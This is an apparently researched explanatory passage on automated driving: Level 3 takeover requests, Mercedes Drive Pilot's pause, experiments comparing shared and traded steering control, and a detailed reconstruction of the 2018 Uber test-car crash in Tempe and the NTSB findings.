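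The car keeps driving after the request and turns off any film on its own screens. It must make the alert stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it brings itself to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on. It stops in its own lane unless it can reach a safer place, such as the hard shoulder.

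During these 10 seconds, the regulation requires the car to deal with whatever happens, including by emergency braking, whereas in the Delft experiment the car would have crashed after 7 seconds. A car that detects roadworks 150 metres ahead at 95 km/h would reach them in less than 6 seconds, so it has to slow down by itself while it waits for the driver.

This makes a slow response from the driver much less dangerous, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard, as the pile-up around the stopped Waymo on US 101 showed. The car can check that the driver is awake, belted and holding the wheel, but not that the driver has understood the traffic.

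### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the best-known Level 3 system in a car that people could buy. Dnistran writes in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to offer one in the United States, in late 2023, on the EQS and S-Class saloons. According to Carscoops, Drive Pilot worked at up to 95 km/h (59 mph) on motorways in Germany but only up to 60 km/h in the United States.

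Suppose a driver in Germany has fallen asleep while watching a film at 95 km/h, and a system that follows the UN timetable signals the driver to take over. If the car holds its speed for 10 seconds, it covers 264 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 87 metres and about 7 seconds, so the car stops roughly 350 metres and 17 seconds after the request. It would need 200 metres at the American limit of 60 km/h, and about 520 at 130 km/h. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest participant took 25.7 seconds, by which time the car would have stopped at any of these speeds.

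At higher speeds, the car must therefore detect its limits much further ahead, which helps explain why Drive Pilot started in slow traffic. But slow motorway traffic is a small part of most people's driving. Mercedes paused the system in January 2026 (electrive, *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance*, 2026) and left it out of the facelifted S-Class. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers.

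WardsAuto reported that American S-Class buyers would instead get "Level 2++", a trade name for Level 2 driver assistance. Mercedes said it was working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, the maximum under the UN regulation, and on a Level 4 robotaxi. The pause was apparently still in force in late 2026, though the definite reports of it date from the start of the year.

### Should developers skip Level 3?

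The best argument for Level 3 is that people do so badly at Level 2. Volvo's drivers expected the car to act, which would be correct in a Level 3 car because it has to handle emergencies itself.

Developers who want to skip Level 3 and go straight from driver assistance to driverless cars can argue that Level 3 still relies on the person at the worst moment. Bainbridge's point about operators having to act on very little information applies more strongly to a driver who was watching a film. Google went straight for driverless cars after its 2012 trial.

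A system that follows the UN regulation largely answers this objection, because it gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over and stops the car if nobody responds. But a car that can recognise its limits, brake in an emergency and stop safely without help already does much of what a Level 4 car does. The developer therefore pays for most of the Level 4 technology, even though the customer still can't sleep or sit in the back.

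Supporters of Level 3 can point out that the driving it leaves to people is the hardest part to automate. A Level 4 car has to get through roadworks by itself or stop safely and wait for help, while a Level 3 car can hand control to a driver who is already in the seat. On motorways, this could make a useful product possible years earlier.

The weakest part of that argument is that the UN regulation requires the car to recognise every situation in which it needs to hand over, but nobody can list them all in advance. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, Waymo said that its software may have failed to recognise the roadworks. A Level 3 car with that fault would have driven in without asking its driver to take over, and the driver might have been watching a film. Test fleets' records also include crashes that happened without any alert. A narrow operating domain reduces the number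 of surprises, which is a good reason to begin with slow traffic on divided roads, but it also makes the product harder to sell.

According to ArenaEV, Mercedes now prefers an assistant that works everywhere to a self-driving system that works only in a traffic jam. That is a reasonable commercial choice, but it isn't evidence that Level 3 is unsafe. On the same stretch of slow motorway, a car that handles emergencies, alerts the driver to take over and stops if the driver doesn't respond is probably safer than one that relies on the driver to notice every failure. Nobody has yet published data on enough miles of Level 3 driving to confirm this. Replacing Drive Pilot with Level 2++ gives Mercedes customers help on many more roads, but they must again watch a car that rarely fails.

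## Experiments on steering and braking shared by driver and machine

A driver who has been reading needs time to make sense of the traffic. Many of Volvo's drivers, who were supposed to be watching, waited for the car to act. Designers of shared control hope to avoid both problems by keeping the person driving the whole time.

The usual alternative to shared control is traded control, in which either the person or the machine drives at any given moment. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives the fullest comparison of the two and grew out of ten years of classroom debates. Abbink defended shared control, de Winter attacked it, and Petermeijer looked for common ground.

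### Three designs

In **haptic guidance**, the driver and the machine hold the same steering wheel. A motor pulls the wheel towards the angle that the machine prefers, with a torque *T* of

*T* = *K* × (desired angle − actual angle)

*K* is the stiffness, or how hard the motor pulls for each degree of disagreement. At 0.2 newton metres per degree, a disagreement of 5 degrees produces a torque of 1 newton metre, which feels roughly like a half-kilogram weight hanging from the rim. When *K* is zero, the driver steers alone. When *K* is so large that nobody can turn the wheel against the motor, steering is automatic. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) defines the design as one in which both parties push on a single control, whose position remains the direct input to the vehicle.

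In **blended control**, a computer reads both commands and sends the car a mixture,

*u* = *a* × human + (1 − *a*) × machine

where *a* is the driver's share, between 0 and 1. The driver may turn the wheel 5 degrees and get the response that 3 degrees would normally produce. Abbink and colleagues warn that drivers then find it hard to tell what the machine is contributing. The car's response to the wheel also keeps changing, which may spoil the driver's sense of how it handles.

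In **envelope protection**, the person drives and the machine intervenes only to prevent a predicted crash. Automatic emergency braking is the simplest example.

### When two good decisions average to a crash

Suppose an obstacle appears straight ahead. The driver steers 5 degrees left to pass it and the machine steers 5 degrees right. Counting left as positive, blending with equal weights gives

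*u* = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0

and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Either decision alone would have avoided it. Averaging fails because the safe angles lie on both sides of a dangerous one. Giving the driver more weight helps only slowly. If the car needs at least 4 degrees to clear the obstacle, the driver's share has to be at least 0.9.

Haptic guidance doesn't automatically escape this. If the driver pulls towards 5 degrees left with stiffness *D*, and the motor pulls towards 5 degrees right with stiffness *K*, the wheel settles where the torques cancel, at

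angle = 5 × (*D* − *K*) / (*D* + *K*)

If the driver and the motor hold the wheel equally stiffly, the steering angle is again zero. But the driver can feel the wheel resisting and can either give way or grip harder. A driver who holds the wheel nine times as stiffly as the motor gets the necessary 4 degrees. Engineers can also cap the motor's torque so that any driver can overpower it, though overpowering it still takes time and effort.

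Abbink and colleagues describe a variant that makes *K* negative around the straight-ahead position. The motor then pushes the wheel away from the centre in whichever direction the driver has started to turn, which speeds up the swerve. In a simulator, this reduced crashes and effort compared with unaided steering, and drivers responded at least a tenth of a second sooner.

A priority rule follows one command instead of averaging the two. If a firm input from the driver always takes priority, the car goes 5 degrees left. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) demonstrates a conditional rule in simulation, in which the machine yields if the driver's command is enough to avoid the obstacle and takes authority if it isn't. On a real road, the rule would work only as well as the machine could assess whether the driver's command was enough.

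The third remedy puts a constraint on the car's final path. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, choose the path that departs least from what the driver is doing, among those that avoid a collision. For our obstacle, that means

minimise (*u* − human)², subject to *u* ≥ 4 or *u* ≤ −4

If the driver steers 5 degrees left, the car does the same. If the driver steers only 1 degree left, the car steers 4 degrees left. If the driver doesn't steer at all, both sides are equally close, so the software needs a rule for choosing one. The real planner works with a whole path, which it keeps recalculating as the car moves. It can't add a constraint for an obstacle that the sensors have missed.

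### From horse riding to Toyota's Guardian

In the NASA report *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) proposed horse riding as a model for driving with a machine that pushes back. A rider and a horse each feel what the other is doing through the reins. On loose reins the horse largely finds its own way, and on tight reins the rider decides. Engineers later built both modes into a flight simulator, with a stiff control stick for loose reins and a softer one for tight reins. De Winter counters that horse riding is difficult, and that riders may run a higher risk of injury and death than people in any other recreation.

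Abbink and colleagues turned the idea into requirements for cars. The driver should always stay in control, feel continuously what the automation is doing and where its limits are, and get better performance or less work. They applied these requirements to speed as well as steering, with an accelerator pedal that stiffens as the car gets closer to the vehicle ahead. Unlike a motorised wheel, such a pedal can't take over completely, because stiffening it only makes it harder to accelerate.

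Schwarting and colleagues at MIT shifted the emphasis from guidance to protection with a planner that they tested in simulations of left turns across traffic, overtaking on busy streets and sharp bends on a race track. Naser, Dorhout and colleagues, also at MIT, converted a 2015 Toyota Prius so that its controllers could combine the driver's commands with the computer's.

Toyota Research Institute (2019) compared Toyota's version, Guardian, to a modern fighter jet, in which a computer translates the pilot's stick movements into aircraft movements that stay within safe limits. The limits are harder to calculate for a car because they depend on what everyone else on the road is about to do. Gill Pratt, who ran the institute, said in Auto Express' *New Toyota Guardian driver assistance revealed at CES 2019* (2019) that drivers feel fully in control most of the time, but near the edge of the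 safe envelope the machine starts to "nudge the driver back into a safe corridor". Guardian is therefore envelope protection with blending at the boundary, where its designers still have to solve the averaging problem.

### Straighter driving, at a higher speed

Guidance makes drivers somewhat more accurate when it works properly. The table combines results from several simulator experiments, so its rows aren't comparable.

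| Measure | Unaided driver | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the centre of a narrow lane | 8.7 cm | 7.4 cm |
| Average speed in that lane | 105.7 km/h | 113.3 km/h |
| Average distance from the centre on a wider road | 23 cm | 14 or 16 cm |
| Hit rate with 1.4 seconds to contact | 21.2% | 15.2% |
| Standard deviation of the time gap to the car ahead | 0.48 seconds | 0.49 to 0.55 seconds |

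The first two rows come from an experiment by Melman and others, which de Winter and colleagues cite. Its 24 participants drove a car 1.8 metres wide between cones along a lane 2.2 metres wide. Guidance kept them 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre, but they drove 7% faster. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, that increase would make it about 15% longer. Reducing the guidance at high speeds prevented the increase in speed.

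In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth*, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter tested 32 people on the wider road, where the gain was larger. They compared continuous guidance with guidance that acts only when the car strays beyond a set limit. An experiment by Mulder and Abbink, summarised in *Buzz Buzz* (2026), found 28% fewer collisions, which would be useful if it held up on real roads. The last row of the table, for guidance through the accelerator pedal, shows no benefit.

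De Winter points out that automatic systems already keep to a lane better than people do. If lane-keeping were the aim, there would be little reason to involve a driver, so the case for sharing control depends on what happens when the machine is wrong.

### When the guidance is wrong or switches off

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, tested this with 24 people at Delft University of Technology. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. They drove 1.4 kilometres of rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. They could steer but not brake.

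Each person did four drives with haptic guidance and four with traded control. In every drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it hadn't detected them. Under haptic guidance, the driver had to push against the motor. Under traded control, the motor switched off when the driver applied a torque above 0.2 newton metres, and started to come back on after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second.

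With guidance, drivers responded 1.33 standard deviations sooner, needed 0.57 standard deviations less peak force, and kept a minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist that was 0.35 standard deviations longer. The average torque that driver and machine applied against each other didn't differ significantly.

The response times may exaggerate guidance's advantage. George and colleagues timed responses under guidance until the driver's torque began to oppose the motor's, and under traded control until the driver gained authority. Under guidance, a driver who just held the wheel still while the motor pulled might therefore count as having responded. Time to collision doesn't have this problem, and guidance's advantage on that measure was modest.

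Participants also knew that the automation might cause a collision, and they experienced the same kind of failure eight times. They therefore represent safety drivers early in a test programme reasonably well, but are poor representatives of car owners whose systems have worked for months.

Losing haptic guidance can be less dangerous than losing full automation. In an experiment that Flemisch and others published in 2008, a simulated sensor failure returned the car to manual control just before a curve. De Winter and colleagues report that drivers with haptic guidance stayed in their lane, while everyone who had been using full automation left the road. De Winter objects that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare. This is a fair objection for a finished product, but a prototype may lose track of a lane marking on any bend.

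Guidance looks worse when compared with ordinary driving. Abbink and colleagues describe an early experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which the automation could follow the road but couldn't detect certain obstacles. Guidance improved path-following by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by 29%. But when drivers had to leave the path to avoid an obstacle, they worked harder and had more collisions than without guidance. The two comparisons are compatible, because someone who is already steering can correct an error sooner than someone who is only watching, but a motor pulling towards an obstacle still makes it harder to avoid.

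### Emergency steering without the driver

De Winter's best evidence against shared control comes from *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020), a simulator experiment with a pedestrian in the car's path. In one condition, the automation disconnected the driver's wheel and steered by itself. In others, the driver and the automation steered together, with strong or weak guidance from the automation. The researchers also made the automation do nothing or steer into oncoming traffic.

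De Winter used the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into danger in 1%.

| Steering design | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Strong haptic guidance | 55 |
| Weak haptic guidance | 228 |

Most of the extra collisions under guidance happened when the automation was right and the driver interfered or didn't steer enough. According to de Winter, automation alone would still do better if it were right only 75% of the time, when it would cause 250 collisions. Given the figures above, strong guidance could do worse than that only if drivers crashed in about 86% or more of the cases where it steered the wrong way, so evidently they could seldom overpower the wheel.

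The calculation starts from real emergencies, so it leaves out false alarms. Automation that can disconnect the driver's wheel could also swerve when nothing is there. If it did so ten times for every real emergency, there would be 10,000 needless swerves in addition to the 1,000 emergencies, and the driver couldn't stop any of them. That is a strong reason to leave the wheel connected in a prototype with unproven perception.

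### Hands on the wheel and mind elsewhere

Abbink argues that a driver who continuously feels the machine's steering stays attentive and learns its limits. Petermeijer calls this plausible but finds little evidence for it, and suggests that after long use a driver might be physically engaged but mentally distracted. Abbink and colleagues conceded in 2011 that, although they could report short-term improvements, there were hardly any experiments on over-reliance, loss of skill or long-term use.

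Some support comes from an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) survey of 1,260 owners of cars with Level 2 systems. Some of these systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections, and others switch off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of systems that stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep driving hands-free when traffic became tense. But the owners were responding to imagined situations, and cautious people may prefer certain brands.

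Drivers' observed behaviour is less encouraging. De Winter treats Volvo's Pilot Assist as a haptic shared-control system, and the versions studied in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* all required hands on the wheel. Drivers still ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on. Two of the three groups were more likely to be distracted in the second half of their month with the car. Drivers may have switched the system on mainly in easy traffic, where they would have been more distracted anyway, but the increase over the month looks like a sign that they were relying on it more.

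Drivers can also rely physically on steering guidance. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) tested 18 people in double lane changes. When a motor guided the steering with fixed strength, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow it. This helped them finish the manoeuvre sooner, but it would be the wrong response if the motor were steering towards a motorcyclist. When the motor adjusted its strength to the driver's forearm muscle activity, workload and the risk of leaving the lane fell for both attentive and distracted drivers.

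A driver who has adjusted to the motor's help may steer badly when it stops. If holding a curve takes 2 newton metres and the motor supplies half, the driver has to double their effort the moment the motor cuts out. Until they do, the wheel turns back towards the centre and the car runs wide. This after-effect could be brief, and the drivers in the 2008 experiment recovered from it. De Winter also worries about lasting effects. He cites research finding that physical guidance may hamper the learning of movements, but nobody has shown this for long-term driving with a motorised wheel.

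Conflict is a more immediate problem. If the driver steers to change lanes while the machine steers to stay in the lane, each pushes against the other. In the Delft experiment, people who fought the wheel more had a weaker sense that the car understood their intentions. Drivers who find this annoying can turn the guidance off and lose its benefits. According to Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, engineers often still tune the torques by rule of thumb.

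De Winter and colleagues describe a test-track experiment in which the automation steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over and the automation switched off. With haptic guidance, the automation stayed on while drivers steered further away against the force of the steering motor. Drivers preferred haptic guidance. Shared control probably makes corrections quicker and easier for drivers who have noticed the danger, but the evidence that it helps them notice is much weaker.

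### What test vehicles can borrow

Abbink would use shared control whenever the driver is responsible for the automation's failures and has to be ready to intervene at any time. A safety driver meets both conditions, yet most test vehicles use traded control. One good reason is that a driver who shares the steering also changes the test. By the torque formula, if the driver holds the wheel a quarter as stiffly as the motor does, the wheel moves a fifth of the way from the software's angle to the driver's preferred angle. If the driver prefers the correct angle, a software error of 5 degrees is reduced to 4. Engineers could record the software's own command and replay it in simulation, but they would lose the direct evidence of how the car drives by itself.

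Developers can still use the experiments' findings on **override thresholds**. The threshold in the Delft experiment was 0.2 newton metres, only about the weight of a 100-gram bar of chocolate at the steering wheel's rim. A threshold this low gives the driver control almost at once, but a bump or a resting hand might switch the system off unnoticed. A higher threshold delays the handover to the driver. If a driver's torque grows by 10 newton metres per second, reaching a threshold of 3 newton metres takes 0.3 seconds. In that time, a car sliding sideways at 1 metre per second would move 30 centimetres closer to the next lane.

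How the automation resumes control matters as much. If it resumes by itself after a second, as it did at Delft, it could steer towards the same cyclist again as soon as the safety driver relaxes. Test vehicles should require a deliberate action, such as pressing a button, to restart it.

Averaging is a particularly bad rule for braking. At 45 mph, a driver who brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 29 metres to stop. If the computer commands no braking and the car averages the two, it needs 58 metres. A safer rule is to apply whichever command brakes harder. The driver then always gets at least as much braking as they request, but lifting their foot won't end phantom braking by the software, so they also need a way to cancel it. Pressing the accelerator is the obvious choice, but it shouldn't cancel braking too easily, since the Volvo participant who had fallen asleep pressed the accelerator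 when asked to brake.

The prototype can also have an **independent emergency brake** as a backup. Toyota Research Institute designed Guardian to work with either a human driver or any company's automated driving system. A conventional emergency brake is less ambitious. Abbink notes that it acts only at the last moment, such as when a collision is less than 0.8 seconds away, so drivers don't rely on it to keep them safe. Acting so late also limits how much it can slow the car. If it starts braking at 7 metres per second squared with 0.8 seconds left, a car travelling at 30 mph still hits a stationary obstacle at about 12 mph, and one travelling at 45 mph hits it at about 30 mph.

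Even so, the difference between 30 and 12 mph could save a pedestrian's life. The brake needs its own sensors and software, because otherwise it will miss whatever the prototype misses. If it fails to prevent a fraction *q* of the crashes that get past both the software and the driver, the crash rate falls to

*R* = *f* × *m* × *q*

where *f* is the software's rate of dangerous failures and *m* is the share that the driver misses. Here *q* has to be measured on those same crashes. A backup that works well in daylight may do little if most of them happen in the dark.

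A backup braking system will sometimes brake when the prototype is driving correctly, which gives developers a reason to switch it off, as Uber did with the Volvo's built-in emergency braking on its test car in Tempe. If false alarms are too frequent, a developer could instead set the system to brake later. It would then prevent fewer collisions, but it could still brake when both the software and the driver had missed someone.

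## The crash investigation in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was alone in the car.

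The fullest account is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators had the software's log, video of the road and the driver, and records of her phone use, so they could reconstruct what the car and the driver were doing in the last six seconds before the crash.

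### Six seconds of changing labels

The car was driving itself at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Herzberg was crossing from the left at a spot with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
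| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its label and its earlier positions. If it labelled something in a traffic lane as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that the object would continue along the lane. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. Speed can't be calculated from one position, so the software treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for several positions to accumulate, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. A few positions in a row would have shown her moving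 steadily towards the Volvo's path.

A second flaw was that the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation. It could still predict a crossing from someone's movement, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

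This hazard was common. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had trained the drivers for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, but its software could not properly predict it.

### One second of suppressed braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency for the first time. From the logged speeds, the car was then about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. To stop in time, it needed to brake at

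*a* = *v*²/2*d* ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared

Police tests showed that the car could average about 9 on that road, but Uber had capped the software's braking at 7.

Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than this cap, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the safety driver time to take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

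After that second, the software would brake if braking within the cap could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, but its design relied on the driver at a moment when hardly any driver could have helped. The car travelled about 19 metres during the one-second suppression and needed about 21 metres to stop, so a driver who first noticed the danger at the start of that second could not have stopped in time. The delay could work only if the driver had already seen Herzberg. Uber's decision not to have the car brake hard afterwards is harder to defend, because by then the software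 had checked the hazard and still predicted a collision.

Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. By a rough calculation, it would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph even without the delay. Uber later quadrupled that limit. With the new limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

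### Where the safety driver was looking

Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. Cabin video showed that she spent nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads (34%) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

In about the last three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap earlier. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

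Phone records show that the safety driver's account was streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, which covers the whole drive on public roads. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said instead that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber staff while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* (2023).

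The video shows the safety driver putting a phone in the console before the drive but does not show the phone's screen, so the evidence that she was watching the show is strong but indirect. If she was reading work messages, Uber would bear more of the blame. In either case, she was not watching the road for about 5 of the last 6 seconds.

The NTSB called the safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, so she may well have come to trust it. But the show on her phone was playing before the car reached a public road, which makes this more deliberate than most of the lapses in Volvo's test-track experiments. People also look at their phones while driving ordinary cars. We can't know from one trip whether she would have put the phone away in a car that failed more often.

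### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. The dashboard video seems to support her, since Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the camera. A police officer driving the same car at 5 mph spotted a colleague with a bicycle and similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. The officer was expecting to see someone, so an ordinary driver would probably have noticed Herzberg from a shorter distance, but the streetlights lit her path and nothing blocked the view.

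The car was still finishing a long bend, where drivers tend to look along their own lane, when its radar first detected her. The NTSB therefore also considered a driver who could have noticed her only after the bend, 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet (74 metres) away. It concluded that this driver could have stopped by braking as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds.

The investigators seem to have subtracted braking time from time to impact. Stopping from 44 mph at 0.92 g, the average braking that police measured, takes about 2.1 seconds. Subtracting that from 3.9 seconds gives 1.8, close to the published figure, and subtracting it from 5.6 seconds gives the 3.5 seconds that the investigators allowed from the first radar detection.

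This method is too strict. The 3.9 seconds is how long the car took to reach Herzberg at nearly constant speed. A braking car covers the ground more slowly, at half its starting speed on average, so 2.1 seconds of braking uses up only as much road as about 1.1 seconds of steady driving. The time-budget formula deals with this by subtracting distances. The following figures are a separate calculation, not the investigators' own. At 44 mph (19.7 metres per second), the car needs 21.4 metres to stop, so

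*T* = (74.1 − 21.4) / 19.7 ≈ 2.7 seconds

A driver who braked less hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would have had about 2.4 seconds. Even a driver who started braking slightly too late to stop might have slowed the car enough for Herzberg to get clear.

Volvo's test-track drivers had 1.7 seconds to start braking, and 72% of them avoided the obstacle. The comparison with Tempe is rough, because the obstacle was directly ahead of the test drivers and many of them steered round it. Herzberg had only just entered the next lane when the car left the bend, and a driver might have spent part of the 2.7 seconds waiting to see whether she would stop or the car would brake. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, which seems right.

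When Vasquez looked up, the car was about 18 metres from the pedestrian and could no longer stop in time. She turned the wheel about a second later, which is not a slow response.

### The protections that Uber had removed

Volvo had built a collision warning and automatic emergency braking into the car, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. For the investigation, Volvo simulated how the two features would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations, because slowing down gave her time to pass, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

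Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and its pedestrian system was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably. Emergency braking would therefore probably have saved Herzberg's life. The warning alone would have been less reliable, since it would have given Vasquez about 1.3 seconds to start braking, and she was looking down.

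Uber switched these systems off because its radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from two systems at once. Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash.

Uber had also removed the second operator about five months before the crash. After replacing that operator's laptop with a simpler tablet, it gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars with the same staff. The driver had to look away from the road to log events, though Vasquez wasn't doing so when the crash happened.

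We don't know whether a second operator would have spotted Herzberg in time to warn Vasquez. But a colleague beside her would almost certainly have noticed that she spent a third of the trip looking down. In this case, the main benefit of a second person would have been to discourage phone use, and doing that requires no fast reactions.

The cabin camera could have served the same purpose if anyone had regularly watched the video. Uber told investigators that spot checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy treated phone use at the wheel as grounds for dismissal. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. If she behaved on earlier trips as she did on this one, checking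 a few randomly chosen minutes of video would probably have caught her.

Nobody at Uber's self-driving division was responsible for assessing these risks together. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no formal safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations filled that role without experience in safety management. The company's drug-testing policy required tests before employment and after a crash, but Vasquez took neither. As far as investigators could tell, drugs were not a factor in the crash, but Uber was not enforcing its own rules.

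Each of Uber's decisions weakened one protection and made it more dangerous to weaken another. Suppressing braking is less risky with a second braking system as a backup, and using a lone driver is less risky if someone checks the cabin video. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that Uber had dropped the observer partly because "everything was going so well", and called that automation complacency too.

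### What Uber and the regulators changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, with two people in each car. At 25 mph, a driver who saw a pedestrian 74 metres ahead would have about 6 seconds to start braking, more than twice as long as at 44 mph.

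The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without waiting, even if it could only soften the impact. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, software from September 2018 labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. This shows that Uber had repaired the faults investigators found, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other hazards, because the engineers already knew what it had to recognise in the simulation.

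After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It added a cabin camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited drivers to 4 hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after 2. Uber also set up a separate safety department and began building a formal safety management system, which it expected to complete by 2024. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete that system.

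The investigators also recommended that NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary, and judge whether the safeguards in them were adequate. At the time, 16 companies had submitted an assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California.

NHTSA declined in March 2020, arguing that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety (NHTSA, 2020). The lack of agreed measures is a fair objection to grading a car's perception software, but a poor reason not to require the reports or check simple things like whether a company monitors its safety drivers. Detecting Uber's lapses in supervision would not have required any new measures.

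The NTSB also urged Arizona to require developers to submit an application explaining how they would deal with inattentive safety drivers, and to have experts review it. Twenty months after the crash, the state still let other developers test as Uber had done. Pennsylvania responded more quickly, issuing guidance in July 2018 that called for a second operator or extra driver training at speeds above 25 mph. Officials said the crash had strongly influenced the guidance. The NTSB asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to review developers' plans before issuing permits.

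### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

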